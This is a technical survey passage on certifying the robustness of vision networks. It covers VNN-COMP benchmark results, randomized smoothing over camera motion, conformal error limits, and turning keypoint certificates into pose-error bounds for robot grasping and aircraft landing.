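Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, in the next competition, Ladner and colleagues evaluated 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on the benchmarks closest to perception.

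| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| ViT | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
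| MetaRoom | Convolutional | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| cGAN | Generator and distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| LinearizeNN | Generator and controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 60 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Every query on the largest network was solved, but some of them change only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 queries undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This could be an advance, but the proposers had removed the queries with easily found counterexamples, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether such proofs are correct.

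Two researchers had the coding agent Claude Code write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, during a two-month project. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

Two of these benchmarks do vary scene parameters. cGAN varies a vehicle's distance, and LinearizeNN varies an aircraft's sideways position and heading. Both get their images from learned generators and also vary latent codes. MetaRoom passes camera movements to the verifier only as separate pixel ranges. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe moves several objects through an explicit geometric image model.

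### Finding the cause of an undecided verdict

Suppose the verifier returns no verdict for a cell in which the tin moves by up to 1 mm either way and the tolerance is 5 mm. The check that needs the least compute is to search for a counterexample among real scenes. A program generates images at many values of $\theta$, runs the network on each and follows the gradient towards larger errors. With one parameter, 1,000 evenly spaced positions are 0.002 mm apart, so the search is unlikely to miss much.

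Searches over thousands of pixels are less reliable. The competition's SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

If the search finds no failure, the next step is to halve the cell. As a cell shrinks towards a single scene, the image bounds shrink towards a single image, and the verifier's bound approaches the network's actual error there. If the bound falls from 6.1 to 4.6 mm in both halves, the whole cell is verified. If the actual error is 4.9 mm somewhere in the cell, the proof will need very small cells near that point. If it is 5.1 mm, the error is over the limit and no cell size will produce a proof.

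When halving becomes too expensive, it helps to know which bounds are loose. Three numbers give a good indication:

1. the largest error found on images $g(\theta)$ from real scenes, for example 3.0 mm;
2. the largest error that an attack finds on any image within the pixel bounds, for example 3.4 mm;
3. the verifier's upper bound on the error, for example 6.1 mm.

The gap between 3.0 and 3.4 mm comes from images that the bounds allow but the scene can't produce. The attack may have missed a worse image, but most of the remaining 2.7 mm probably comes from the network bounds. If so, the sensible remedies are better slopes, more branching or certified training.

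If the attack had found an error of 5.8 mm instead, the set of images would already contain a violation. Tightening the network bounds would not help, and the image bounds would need to be tighter or keep more of their dependence on $\theta$. This happened with the separate pixel ranges in Brückner and Lomuscio's comparison. For 3 by 3 blur, the verifier found a concrete counterexample for all 95 queries on the digit classifiers and ResNet-18.

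## Using sampled scenes when a proof is out of reach

Fifteen objects standing on a table have 45 scene parameters, far too many for a verifier to divide the parameter space into cells. An engineer can instead run the network on a few thousand random scenes, for example from a scene generator. Such samples can support three kinds of guarantee: a bound on how often the network fails, a certificate for a modified network that averages its answers over random changes, or an error limit that most new estimates will stay within.

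### Three thousand scenes without a failure

If the network fails in a share $p$ of all scenes, the chance that $n$ independent scenes all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. With 3,000 scenes and no failures, the bound is 0.1%. One failure raises it to about 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

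The bound does not depend on the number of scene parameters, so 3,000 scenes give the same bound for two objects as for fifteen. However, a failure rate bound of one in a million requires 3 million scenes, which take 35 days at one second per scene.

Random sampling can easily miss a bad arrangement. Suppose the centres of the tin and the mug are uniformly random in the 40 by 40 cm area, without overlaps, and the network fails whenever the tin is in one particular 5 cm square and the mug is in another. About 0.028% of scenes have this arrangement, so a test of 3,000 random scenes has a 43% chance of including none of them. The 0.1% bound is still correct, but it applies only if arrangements occur as often as they did in the test. If somebody regularly puts the tin and the mug in those two squares, the network will fail regularly.

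The scenes must also be independent, which 3,000 frames from ten videos are not. The engineer must choose the network before seeing the results. If 20 networks each fail in 0.1% of scenes, the chance that at least one of them passes all 3,000 is about 64%, so picking one that passed proves little. Retraining on the failures and repeating the test on the same scenes has a similar problem, and both cases require new scenes.

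### Averaging over random movements

Randomised smoothing certifies a network's majority answer over many randomly altered copies of an input. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) summarises the original form, in which the program adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and returns the label that the network gives most often. The same argument works for camera movements.

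Suppose a robot takes many pictures from camera positions scattered sideways around the intended one, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 mm, and reports the most common label. The network labels the object "tin" at 90% of these positions and "mug" at the rest. How far can the centre of the scatter move before "tin" loses its majority?

In the worst case, all the failing positions lie together on one side. Ten percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the failures begin 12.8 mm from the centre. Moving the camera by 12.8 mm puts this border in the middle of the scatter, and half of the pictures fail. Any smaller movement leaves "tin" with a majority, and so does any other arrangement of the failing positions. In general, the certified movement $r$ satisfies

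$$r < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the share of the most common label, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the share of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The program has to estimate these shares from a finite number of pictures. If 1,000 pictures all give "tin", the zero-failure calculation shows with 99% confidence that $p_A$ is at least $0.01^{1/1000} = 0.9954$. The certified movement is then 2.6 standard deviations, or 26 mm, which is the most that 1,000 pictures can certify at this confidence level.

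The certificate covers only the majority answer. In the example, the network is wrong at 10% of the positions, possibly including the intended one. The certificate gives no guarantee to a robot that takes one picture and runs the network once.

### From rotated pictures to moving cameras

The argument requires that two movements in a row equal one combined movement. Image rotation doesn't quite meet this requirement, because the program interpolates between pixels each time. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees therefore gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) bounds this interpolation error in several ways, which give guarantees of different strengths.

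A year later, in *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues smoothed the classifier with pixel noise instead of random rotations and computed its certified Euclidean radius at many sampled angles. They then used a Lipschitz constant to bound the distance between the picture at any angle and the picture at the nearest sampled angle. If this distance is always smaller than the radius, the label holds over the whole range.

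On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% of 500 test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong and typically took between 200 and 2,000 seconds to compute. When attacks searched for harmful angles, the smoothed classifier kept 37.8% accuracy and an ordinary network kept 37.0%. For rotation, smoothing therefore provided a guarantee but almost no gain in measured robustness. By contrast, for brightness changes of up to 40%, they certified 70.0% of images, while attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 18.4%. *GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to more complex image transformations, with similar results on the simple ones.

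Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to real changes of viewpoint in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. They placed 20 objects, one at a time, on a small table in a simulated room and stored the room as a dense cloud of coloured points. A program can use this cloud to draw the view from any nearby camera position, including whatever the movement hides or reveals. They certified 81.7% of the test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm along the viewing direction, using 1,000 random positions per image and 99% confidence. That range is 10,000 times as wide as the 0.01 mm that Kaulen and colleagues give as an example for the MetaRoom verification benchmark, which uses the same dataset, but it comes from a statistical certificate for an averaged classifier rather than a proof for a single network.

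Hu and colleagues tested one direction of movement at a time, but their theorem also covers combinations. Each movement is divided by its own standard deviation, and the square root of the sum of the squared results must stay below the limit. With 1,000 pictures, the limit is 2.6 standard deviations for a single parameter, or 1.3 for each of four parameters that vary equally, measured in standard deviations. Adding parameters therefore shrinks the certified range for each one, but it doesn't increase the number of pictures, so the method avoids the rapid growth in the number of cells.

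Obtaining the random views is the main practical difficulty. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate needs a point cloud of the entire room. A robot with a camera on its arm can take the extra pictures itself, and they tried this with six objects and movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees. Averaging ten pictures improved the worst-case result in five of the six directions of movement, but only by one to four of the 114 test poses, and they computed no certificates for the real robot. Smoothing over the tin's position would be even harder, because the robot would have to push the tin around or render it in places where it has never stood.

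*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) again used pixel noise and divided the camera's range into small steps, much as TSS does for rotation. It reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected images, and one version needs only the point cloud from a single frame. Deterministic methods were developed over the same period. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that statistical certificates are not enough for safety-critical uses because some may be false. It reports that its deterministic proofs take less computation than smoothing for small movements.

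### A turning vehicle seen by camera and lidar

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) moves an object instead of the camera. In the driving simulator CARLA, a vehicle ahead turns by up to 30 degrees in each direction or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 m away. The detectors receive a camera image, a lidar scan (a set of 3D points measured with a laser) or both, and output a three-dimensional box.

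For such outputs, the program takes the median instead of a majority vote. It adds noise to the pixels and lidar points many times and computes the median of each output number, such as the box's position or its confidence score. It does this for a grid of angles 0.1 degrees apart. Let $M_x$ be a bound on the distance from the image at any angle to the nearest grid image, $M_p$ the same for the lidar points, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ the noise levels. The median at any angle in the range is then at least the smallest $q$-quantile of the noisy outputs at the grid angles, where

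$$q = \Phi(-d), \qquad d = \sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2}$$

If $d$ is 1, $q$ is 16%. By symmetry, the median is then at most the largest 84% quantile. These limits on each number give a lower bound on the overlap between the predicted and the true box.

The table shows the percentage of 62 scenarios certified for each movement. "Detected" requires a confidence of 0.8, and "box" requires an intersection over union of 0.5. The figures in brackets show the percentage that survived a search over a grid ten times finer.

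| Detector and sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: box | Distance: detected | Distance: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon, camera | 76 (81) | 0 (3) | 27 (27) | 0 (2) |
| SECOND, lidar | 0 (0) | 0 (55) | 0 (0) | 0 (81) |
| CLOCs, both | 50 (50) | 53 (98) | 61 (84) | 48 (81) |
| FocalsConv, both | 100 (100) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (8) |

For turning vehicles, FocalsConv has the best possible certificate for detection and the worst possible one for the box. In every scenario, the search found an angle at which the box was wrong, so loose bounds don't explain the poor box result. A user who chose a detector by its certified detection rate would therefore pick one that misplaces the vehicle at some angle in every scenario. CLOCs has half the certified detection rate but much better boxes. These results cover only four detectors and one simulated town, so they are more a warning than evidence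 of a general pattern.

The certificates also depend on the assumption, used to compute $M_x$ and $M_p$, that no two images within a small enough step differ by more than the images at the step's two ends. Huang and colleagues checked this on random pairs but say it is hard to prove. A pixel that switches between two surfaces mid-step could violate it. TSS doesn't need this assumption for flat pictures, because it can derive a Lipschitz constant.

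Both methods need a grid, which requires many more network runs when several parameters vary. The turning test uses 600 steps with 1,000 noisy samples each, or 600,000 network runs per scenario. Also varying the distance, over the 500 steps used in the distance test, would take 300 million runs.

### Calibrating an error limit on held-out scenes

Conformal prediction finds an error limit instead of testing a fixed one. The engineer measures the network's error on $m$ scenes that played no part in training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a share $1-\epsilon$ of new scenes, the limit is the error with rank

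$$\ell = \lceil (m+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

With 99 scenes and $\epsilon = 5\%$, the rank is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4.2 mm, the error in a new scene is at most 4.2 mm with a probability of at least 95%, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order and does not exceed 4.2 mm in 95 of them.

This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scenes is equally likely. Scenes drawn independently from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. It fails if the camera bracket sags after calibration, if the engineer picks tidy scenes by hand, or if the robot moves to another kitchen, where the robot needs a new check.

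The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For one set of 99 scenes, the chance that the limit really covers more than 95% of new scenes is only about 56%. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore use a guarantee with two levels, in which the confidence that coverage exceeds $1-\epsilon$ is

$$1 - \text{betacdf}_{1-\epsilon}(\ell,\; m+1-\ell)$$

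Here, betacdf is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Choosing rank 98 instead of 95 raises the confidence from 56% to 96%, but also raises the error limit. If $\ell = m$, the limit is the largest error observed and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound, $1-(1-\epsilon)^m$. The largest of 3,000 errors therefore covers 99.9% of new scenes with 95% confidence.

Hashemi and colleagues apply this to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. If each pixel has a separate guarantee, the simplest way to keep the joint failure probability at 5% over 640 by 480 pixels is to allow each pixel a failure probability of only about one in six million. A single limit for all outputs avoids this but tends to be very loose. The team instead encloses a sample of network outputs in a convex shape and uses conformal prediction only to bound how far the network's output departs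 from an approximation that stays inside that shape. They tested the method on street scenes and medical images.

Their calibration samples are random alterations of one image, so the guarantee covers further alterations of that image but not new scenes. For the tin, the engineer would calibrate on complete scenes. If the network estimates position and yaw, the score for each scene can be the largest error relative to its tolerance, so that one guarantee covers all the outputs.

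A conformal limit can still fail for a whole group of scenes. If the mug partly covers the tin in 4% of scenes, a 95% limit can be wrong in all of them. Calibrating separately on scenes with partly covered tins solves this, but the method works only for groups that someone has identified.

### Searching for arrangements that fail

Most randomly sampled scenes are easy for the network. A directed search uses earlier results to choose the next scene, typically by changing the scene in the direction that increases the error. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* cites work that searches for three-dimensional viewpoints from which recognition fails.

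In the example with two bad 5 cm squares, random sampling needs about 3,600 scenes on average to find a failure. If the error rises gradually as the objects approach the squares, a search of 1,000 runs, with 50 steps from each of 20 random starting points, may find one. If the error stays constant until they reach the squares, it can't guide the search, which then does no better than random sampling. The search must also reject scenes in which objects overlap, such as a mug inside a tin.

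Gradient-based search often works poorly for physical movements. Hu and colleagues instead used evenly spaced camera positions, citing earlier findings that gradient attacks do no better than a grid because the error has many separate peaks. A grid becomes infeasible with more than a few parameters, so researchers usually run repeated searches from random starting points instead.

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, and it doesn't provide a confidence level either. When Hu and colleagues moved the camera up to 5 cm sideways, one smoothed classifier got 82.5% of images right at all five tested positions, and 80.0% right at all positions when they tested 100. They could certify only 70.8%. For the 9.2% that passed all 100 tests but weren't certified, either more testing would find failures or the certification method is too weak to prove there are none.

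The result also depends on the range searched. In the turning test, the search found no missed detections by the unsmoothed CLOCs within 20 degrees, but within 25 degrees it found a missed detection in 79% of scenarios. A search also does not measure how often failures happen. Finding 40 failing scenes in 1,000 search runs does not mean the failure rate is 4%, because the search is designed to find failures.

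### Choosing a method

| Claim needed | Method | Practical number of scene parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No failure anywhere in the range | Proof over cells | One to three, or more if objects do not interact |
| Averaged answer stays correct throughout the range | Smoothing with pixel noise and a grid | One or two |
| Averaged answer stays correct near one scene | Smoothing over the movement itself | Several, with a shrinking range |
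| Failures are rare in scenes from a known source | Independent random scenes | Any number |
| Most new errors stay below a measured limit | Conformal prediction | Any number |
| An example of a failure | Directed search | Dozens, if the error changes gradually |

It makes sense to search for failures before attempting a proof, because a single failure within the permitted range shows that the network is not robust across that range. After repairs, the engineer needs new random scenes to estimate the failure rate. A low failure rate is not enough if someone can deliberately choose the worst arrangement or if a single failure is unacceptable. The engineer then has to either prove robustness or narrow the range of permitted scenes.

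A partial proof greatly reduces the number of network runs that sampling needs. In the earlier example, the certified cells contained 9,700 of 10,000 generated scenes. With 95% confidence, at most 3.3% of the generator's scenes fall outside them. The engineer then draws scenes until 3,000 have fallen outside and runs the network only on those. If it never fails, then with at least 90% confidence, the failure rate outside the cells is below 0.1% and the overall rate is below $0.033 \cdot 0.001$, or about 0.0033%. Reaching the same bound without the proof would take about 70,000 network runs.

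## Turning a certificate into a limit on pose error

A robot needs the tin's position in millimetres to pick it up, but many certificates limit other quantities, such as how many pixels a keypoint may move. Converting pixels into millimetres and degrees takes some geometry, and the result depends on the object's distance and on which pixels are wrong.

### Measuring position and rotation errors

If an object is at position $t$ and the network outputs $\hat t$, the translation error is the distance $\|\hat t - t\|$. Many applications instead set a separate limit for each axis, because a gripper, for example, may tolerate 20 mm of error in height but only 5 mm sideways. Limits of 5 mm on each of three axes allow a translation error of up to 8.7 mm.

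For rotation, a single turn about some axis always leads from the estimated orientation to the true one, and the size of that turn is the rotation error. If the matrices $R$ and $\hat R$ describe the true and estimated orientations,

$$\text{rotation error} = \arccos\frac{\operatorname{trace}(\hat R^\top R) - 1}{2}$$

A common alternative compares roll, pitch and yaw separately. This is easier to write as a requirement, but errors of 10 degrees in all three angles can combine into a single rotation of about 17 degrees. When the pitch is close to 90 degrees, roll and yaw are rotations about almost the same axis, so two nearly identical orientations can have very different roll and yaw values.

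Symmetric objects need an exception. A plain tin looks the same after any rotation about its vertical axis, so its yaw has no correct value and the requirement should omit it. For an object with a few separate symmetries, such as a square box with four identical sides, the usual remedy is to compute the rotation error against each equivalent orientation and take the smallest.

The mug's handle gives it a definite yaw, but the camera can't always see the handle. Suppose the body hides it over a 60-degree range of yaw, so that the image is the same throughout. The network then gives one answer for the whole range, and its yaw error must reach at least 30 degrees somewhere in it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) covers both hidden features and symmetry by requiring that any two poses that produce the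 same image lie within a small distance $\delta$ of each other. The user must exclude orientations that break this rule. For a plain octagonal sign, which looks the same after every turn of 45 degrees, the permitted range of roll would have to be narrower than 45 degrees.

### What one pixel is worth

The depth $Z$ of an object of known width $W$ follows from its width $w$ in the image:

$$Z = \frac{fW}{w}, \qquad \text{so one pixel of error in } w \text{ changes } Z \text{ by about } \frac{Z^2}{fW}$$

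The tin is 80 pixels wide at 1 m. If the network measures 81 pixels, it places the tin about 1.25 cm too close. At 2 m the tin is only 40 pixels wide, and the same one-pixel error makes the estimate about 5 cm too close. Sideways errors grow only in proportion to the distance.

| Error of one pixel in | At 1 m | At 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 1.25 mm sideways | 2.5 mm sideways |
| Width of the tin | 12.5 mm in depth | 50 mm in depth |
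| Width of the mug | 15.6 mm in depth | 62.5 mm in depth |

The image's sensitivity to rotation is just as uneven. A flat label 10 cm wide that faces the camera from 1 m must turn about 9 degrees before its image narrows by one pixel. If the label is already at 45 degrees to the camera, one more degree is enough.

The pose error also depends on how the errors in the marks combine. Suppose a network marks the left and right edges of the tin. If it places both marks one pixel too far to the right, the estimated sideways position is off by 1.25 mm and the depth is correct. If it places each mark one pixel too far outwards, the sideways position is correct but the depth is off by about 2.5 cm. A certificate guaranteeing that every mark is within one pixel of the truth allows both cases.

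### From keypoints to a pose

Many pose estimators work in two stages. A network first produces one heatmap for each keypoint, an image whose values indicate how likely each pixel is to be that keypoint. The brightest pixel, or a weighted average of all pixels, gives the keypoint's position $v_k$. The second stage knows where each keypoint lies on the object, at a three-dimensional position $p_k$, and looks for the pose that explains the detected positions best:

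$$(\hat R, \hat t) = \arg\min_{R,\,t} \; \sum_k \left\| \pi(R\,p_k + t) - v_k \right\|^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the pinhole projection from a point in space to a pixel. This minimisation is called the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem, where $n$ is the number of keypoints. The second stage contains no neural network, so turning a certificate for the keypoints into a limit on pose error requires a bound on how much keypoint errors can change the solution of the minimisation.

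Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified the first stage of such a system in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023). Boeing had built the system to estimate an aircraft's pose during landing from 16 keypoints: the runway's four corners and twelve points on its painted markings. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million parameters. The researchers extended the verifier VENUS to handle it and required every keypoint to stay on the same pixel when the image changed.

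The tests used 20 images, with a limit of three hours per query. For brightness changes of up to 0.05 either way, VENUS proved 16 images robust and found counterexamples for four. For contrast changes of up to 5%, it proved 18 robust and found counterexamples for two. Robustness to independent noise on every pixel was much harder to prove. VENUS proved all 20 images robust at a radius of $10^{-8}$, but at $10^{-3}$ it proved none, found counterexamples for eight and ran out of time on twelve. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of $10^{-3}$ is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

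Requiring a keypoint's predicted pixel to stay the same is probably stricter than landing needs, but the pixels are coarse. The system shrinks photographs from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to 112 by 112, so one pixel in the small image is about 36 pixels wide in the original. Kouvaros and Leofante's team did not carry the keypoint results through PnP, so their proofs give no limit on pose error in metres or degrees.

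### From a pose tolerance back to keypoint limits

In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) work backward from a fixed pose tolerance to calculate how far each keypoint may move before the pose exceeds it. The verifier then only has to check that the keypoints stay within those limits.

The calculation uses sensitivity analysis, which describes how the solution of a minimisation problem moves when its data change slightly. Let $G$ be the sum that PnP minimises, $\xi$ the six pose numbers and $v$ the list of all keypoint coordinates. At the minimum, the slope of $G$ with respect to $\xi$ is zero. If the keypoints shift by $\delta v$, the pose has to shift by a $\delta\xi$ that makes the slope zero again, which to a first approximation gives

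$$\delta \xi = M\,\delta v, \qquad M = -\,G_{\xi\xi}^{-1}\,G_{\xi v}$$

where the subscripts denote second derivatives. For the tin on the camera's axis at 1 m, with errors of $e_1$ and $e_2$ pixels at its left and right edges, this becomes

$$\delta X = 1.25 \cdot \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \text{ mm}, \qquad \delta Z = -12.5\,(e_2 - e_1) \text{ mm}$$

Suppose the tolerance is 5 mm sideways and 12.5 mm in depth. The average of the two errors may then be up to 4 pixels, but their difference may be at most 1 pixel.

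The verification tools available to the team could not check a condition that links several keypoints, so each coordinate $j$ needs its own limit $b_j$. The limits must keep the pose within its tolerance $\epsilon_i$ for each pose number $i$, even if all the errors combine in the worst way:

$$\kappa \sum_j |M_{ij}|\,b_j \le \epsilon_i$$

An optimiser makes the limits as large as this condition allows, and choosing $\kappa$ above 1 adds a safety margin. For the tin, with $\kappa = 1$, the depth condition is $b_1 + b_2 \le 1$, so each edge may be off by up to half a pixel. These separate limits cover only one sixteenth of the combinations that the tolerance permits. They exclude, for example, the harmless case in which both edges shift 3 pixels to the right.

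The formula for $M$ is exact only for infinitely small errors. To test how much this matters, Luo and colleagues shifted every keypoint coordinate to its limit, with random signs, and solved PnP again. At their standard tolerance with $\kappa = 1$, the pose stayed within the tolerance in 99.90% of samples. Doubling the tolerance lowered this to 98.8%, while keeping the standard tolerance and setting $\kappa$ to 1.5 raised it to 99.9993%. Errors with random signs mostly cancel out, so the samples rarely come near the worst case. A few still broke the tolerance, which suggests that the approximation is sometimes badly wrong. The pose limit is therefore not a sound bound.

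### The images and the modified network

The team tested the method on pictures of an airplane parked at an airport, with 23 keypoints on its surface. Their image set is a convex hull, which contains every weighted average of an original picture $X_0$ and a few altered ones:

$$\Big\{\, \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i X_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i = 1 \,\Big\}$$

The hull describes changes in brightness and contrast well. If an altered picture shows a truck beside the airplane, the hull also contains the truck at every degree of transparency. But it does not describe movement. Averaging a picture of the tin at 0 mm with one at 10 mm produces a double exposure with two faint edges on each side, and no weighting produces the tin at 5 mm. Luo and colleagues say that the hull covers neither a shifted object nor a moved camera, so it cannot replace sets of images that represent camera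 movement, like those on which Ji and colleagues ran a pose estimator.

They also changed the end of the network, because the softmax function that normalises the heatmaps contains exponentials that are difficult to bound. The modified version divides each heatmap into patches and picks the one with the highest average value. If a keypoint may be off by 2 pixels in each direction, the patches are 5 by 5 pixels and one of them is centred on the true position. The verifier only has to prove that the centred patch has the highest average, which is the same kind of requirement as for a classifier.

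The two versions agree if every heatmap has a single symmetric peak, but otherwise they can differ. In one dimension, suppose the correct patch contains the values 5, 6 and 5, and its neighbour contains 0, 9 and 0. The correct patch has the higher average, but the brightest pixel is in the neighbour. Luo and colleagues measured the heatmaps for 7,000 pictures and found them close to symmetric, but a proof for a whole image set would need this to hold for every picture in the set.

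With two added people or vehicles beside the airplane, they verified 55.0% of the pictures at the standard tolerance and 88.5% when they raised it by half. With four objects overlapping the airplane, the shares were 28.0% and 50.4%. These figures use $\kappa = 1$. With a safety margin of $\kappa = 1.5$, the 55.0% fell to 16.9%. A larger network, a ResNet-18 with about 12 million parameters, reached 93.5% when the alterations were squares of 3 by 3 random pixels away from the airplane, and 94.0% when the squares covered keypoints. Those queries took about 5 and 26 minutes on average, respectively.

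The tolerances are wide. The standard tolerance is 10 degrees about each axis, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in depth. The ResNet-18 results use tolerances 50% larger, at 15 degrees and up to 30 m.

### Limits for all keypoints together

Separate limits exclude most of the permitted combinations of keypoint errors even for the tin, which has two keypoint coordinates in the example, and the airplane has 46. When Luo and colleagues drew random pose errors within the standard tolerance, only about 3 in 100,000 produced keypoint errors within all the separate limits. We can therefore conclude very little about the network from a failed verification.

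Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, analyze the keypoints jointly. They compute a set that contains every combination of heatmaps the network can produce for the image set. A solver then searches this set for heatmaps whose brightest pixels form a forbidden combination of errors. If there are none, the requirement holds for all the images. If the solver finds some, the result is "unknown", because the computed set may include heatmaps that the network never produces. The method works with the brightest pixel directly, so it needs neither the patches nor the assumption of symmetric peaks.

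The paper's small example has two keypoints in a 3 by 3 image, and the sum of the four coordinate errors must lie between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible combinations of errors, 30 meet this condition, and the separate limits allow three of those 30.

The table compares the two methods on the airplane pictures, using the smaller network and one added object. "Sampled" is the share of pictures for which 100 random blends all met the requirement, which is an upper limit on the share that any method could prove. All figures are percentages of the pictures that met the tolerance before any alteration.

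| Tolerance (each angle, depth) | Object beside airplane: sampled | Joint | Separate | Object on airplane: sampled | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, 20 m | 100 | 99.5 | 47.5 | 100 | 95.4 | 50.0 |
| 5°, 10 m | 100 | 99.0 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 0 |
| 2°, 4 m | 100 | 71.6 | 0 | 96.3 | 64.2 | 0 |
| 1°, 2 m | 88.7 | 10.3 | 0 | 76.3 | 6.2 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 5 degrees, the older method made a network that passes every test look completely fragile. The network's coarse input images, 64 by 64 pixels, probably contribute to this. The older method rounds its limits to whole pixels, so a tight tolerance can leave a keypoint no room to move.

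The joint method still has trouble with large image sets. With four objects on the airplane and the widest tolerance, it verified 51.6% of the pictures and the older method verified 31.0%, although all of them passed the sampled test. The joint method took an average of 231 seconds per picture, compared with 66 for the older method. In the strictest row of the table, only 97 of the 200 unaltered pictures met the tolerance, so the 10.3% represents 10 of the 200 pictures.

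Luo and Liu prove that their method is sound for the keypoints, but they derive the keypoint condition from the pose tolerance using the same linear approximation as before. For the tin at 1 m, that approximation permits a width error of 16 pixels when the depth tolerance is 20 cm. But if the width is measured as 64 pixels instead of 80, the estimated depth is 1.25 m, an error of 25 cm.

PnP can also jump from one solution to another, which a derivative does not capture. For example, a flat label 10 cm wide and 12.5 cm tall, viewed from 1 m, has an image 79 pixels wide whether it turns 9 degrees to the left or to the right. Only small differences in perspective distinguish the two directions, such as one side edge being 1.6 pixels taller than the other. Moving each corner by about one pixel changes one image into the other, so keypoint errors of that size can cause a rotation error of 18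 degrees.

### A set of poses from one image

Ladner and colleagues compute their guaranteed set of poses without any network, from one image and the exact shape of a flat target.

If the tin's image is 80 pixels wide and each edge could be off by up to half a pixel, the true width is between 79 and 81 pixels. The depth is then between 0.988 and 1.013 m, and the sideways position is known to within about 0.6 mm. If the tin's real width could be anything from 9.9 to 10.1 cm, the depth range would grow to between 0.978 and 1.023 m. Ladner and colleagues' method can include such uncertainty in the target and in the camera.

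With six pose parameters, the program first divides the full range of poses into boxes, before the camera is in use. For each box, it computes all the pixels that the target could cover and a region for each corner of the target. When an image arrives, the program discards every box that could not have produced it. In the remaining boxes, the lit pixels limit where each corner can be, which narrows the possible poses. The program approximates the relation between pose and corner position by a linear function, much as Luo and colleagues do, but it also bounds the approximation error and adds it to the result, so the final set is sound.

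The tests used simulated landing approaches with three kinds of runway marking, and real pictures of a road sign for slow vehicles. The table gives averages. Volume is the size of the final set as a percentage of the full range of poses.

| Target | Boxes | Boxes left after filtering | Volume | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30" | 5,979 | 42 | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Runway letter "R" | 3,966 | 29 | 0.30% | 2.1 s |
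| Runway stripes | 1,405 | 31 | 0.64% | 2.1 s |
| Road sign, raw images | 666 | 89 | 5.54% | 3.4 s |
| Road sign, cleaned images | 666 | 49 | 1.17% | 2.1 s |

The set contained the true pose in all 100 simulated cases and all 138 real ones. The simulated results mainly confirm that the program behaves as proved. The real images also test the proof's assumptions. If the images were independent, 138 successes would show with 95% confidence that the method fails on fewer than about 2% of such images.

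A set with a small volume in six dimensions can still be wide along each one. If a set with 1.17% of the volume spanned the same fraction of every parameter's range, that fraction would be 48%. The sign's position varied over a range of 1 along each axis, apparently in metres, so the set would be about 48 cm wide along each of those axes. The sets are probably much narrower sideways than in some other directions, but we can't tell how narrow from the volume alone. To get an error limit for the tin, a robot could use the middle of the set as its estimate and half the set's width along each axis as the limit. If the limit is too large, the robot could move closer and take another picture instead of gripping.

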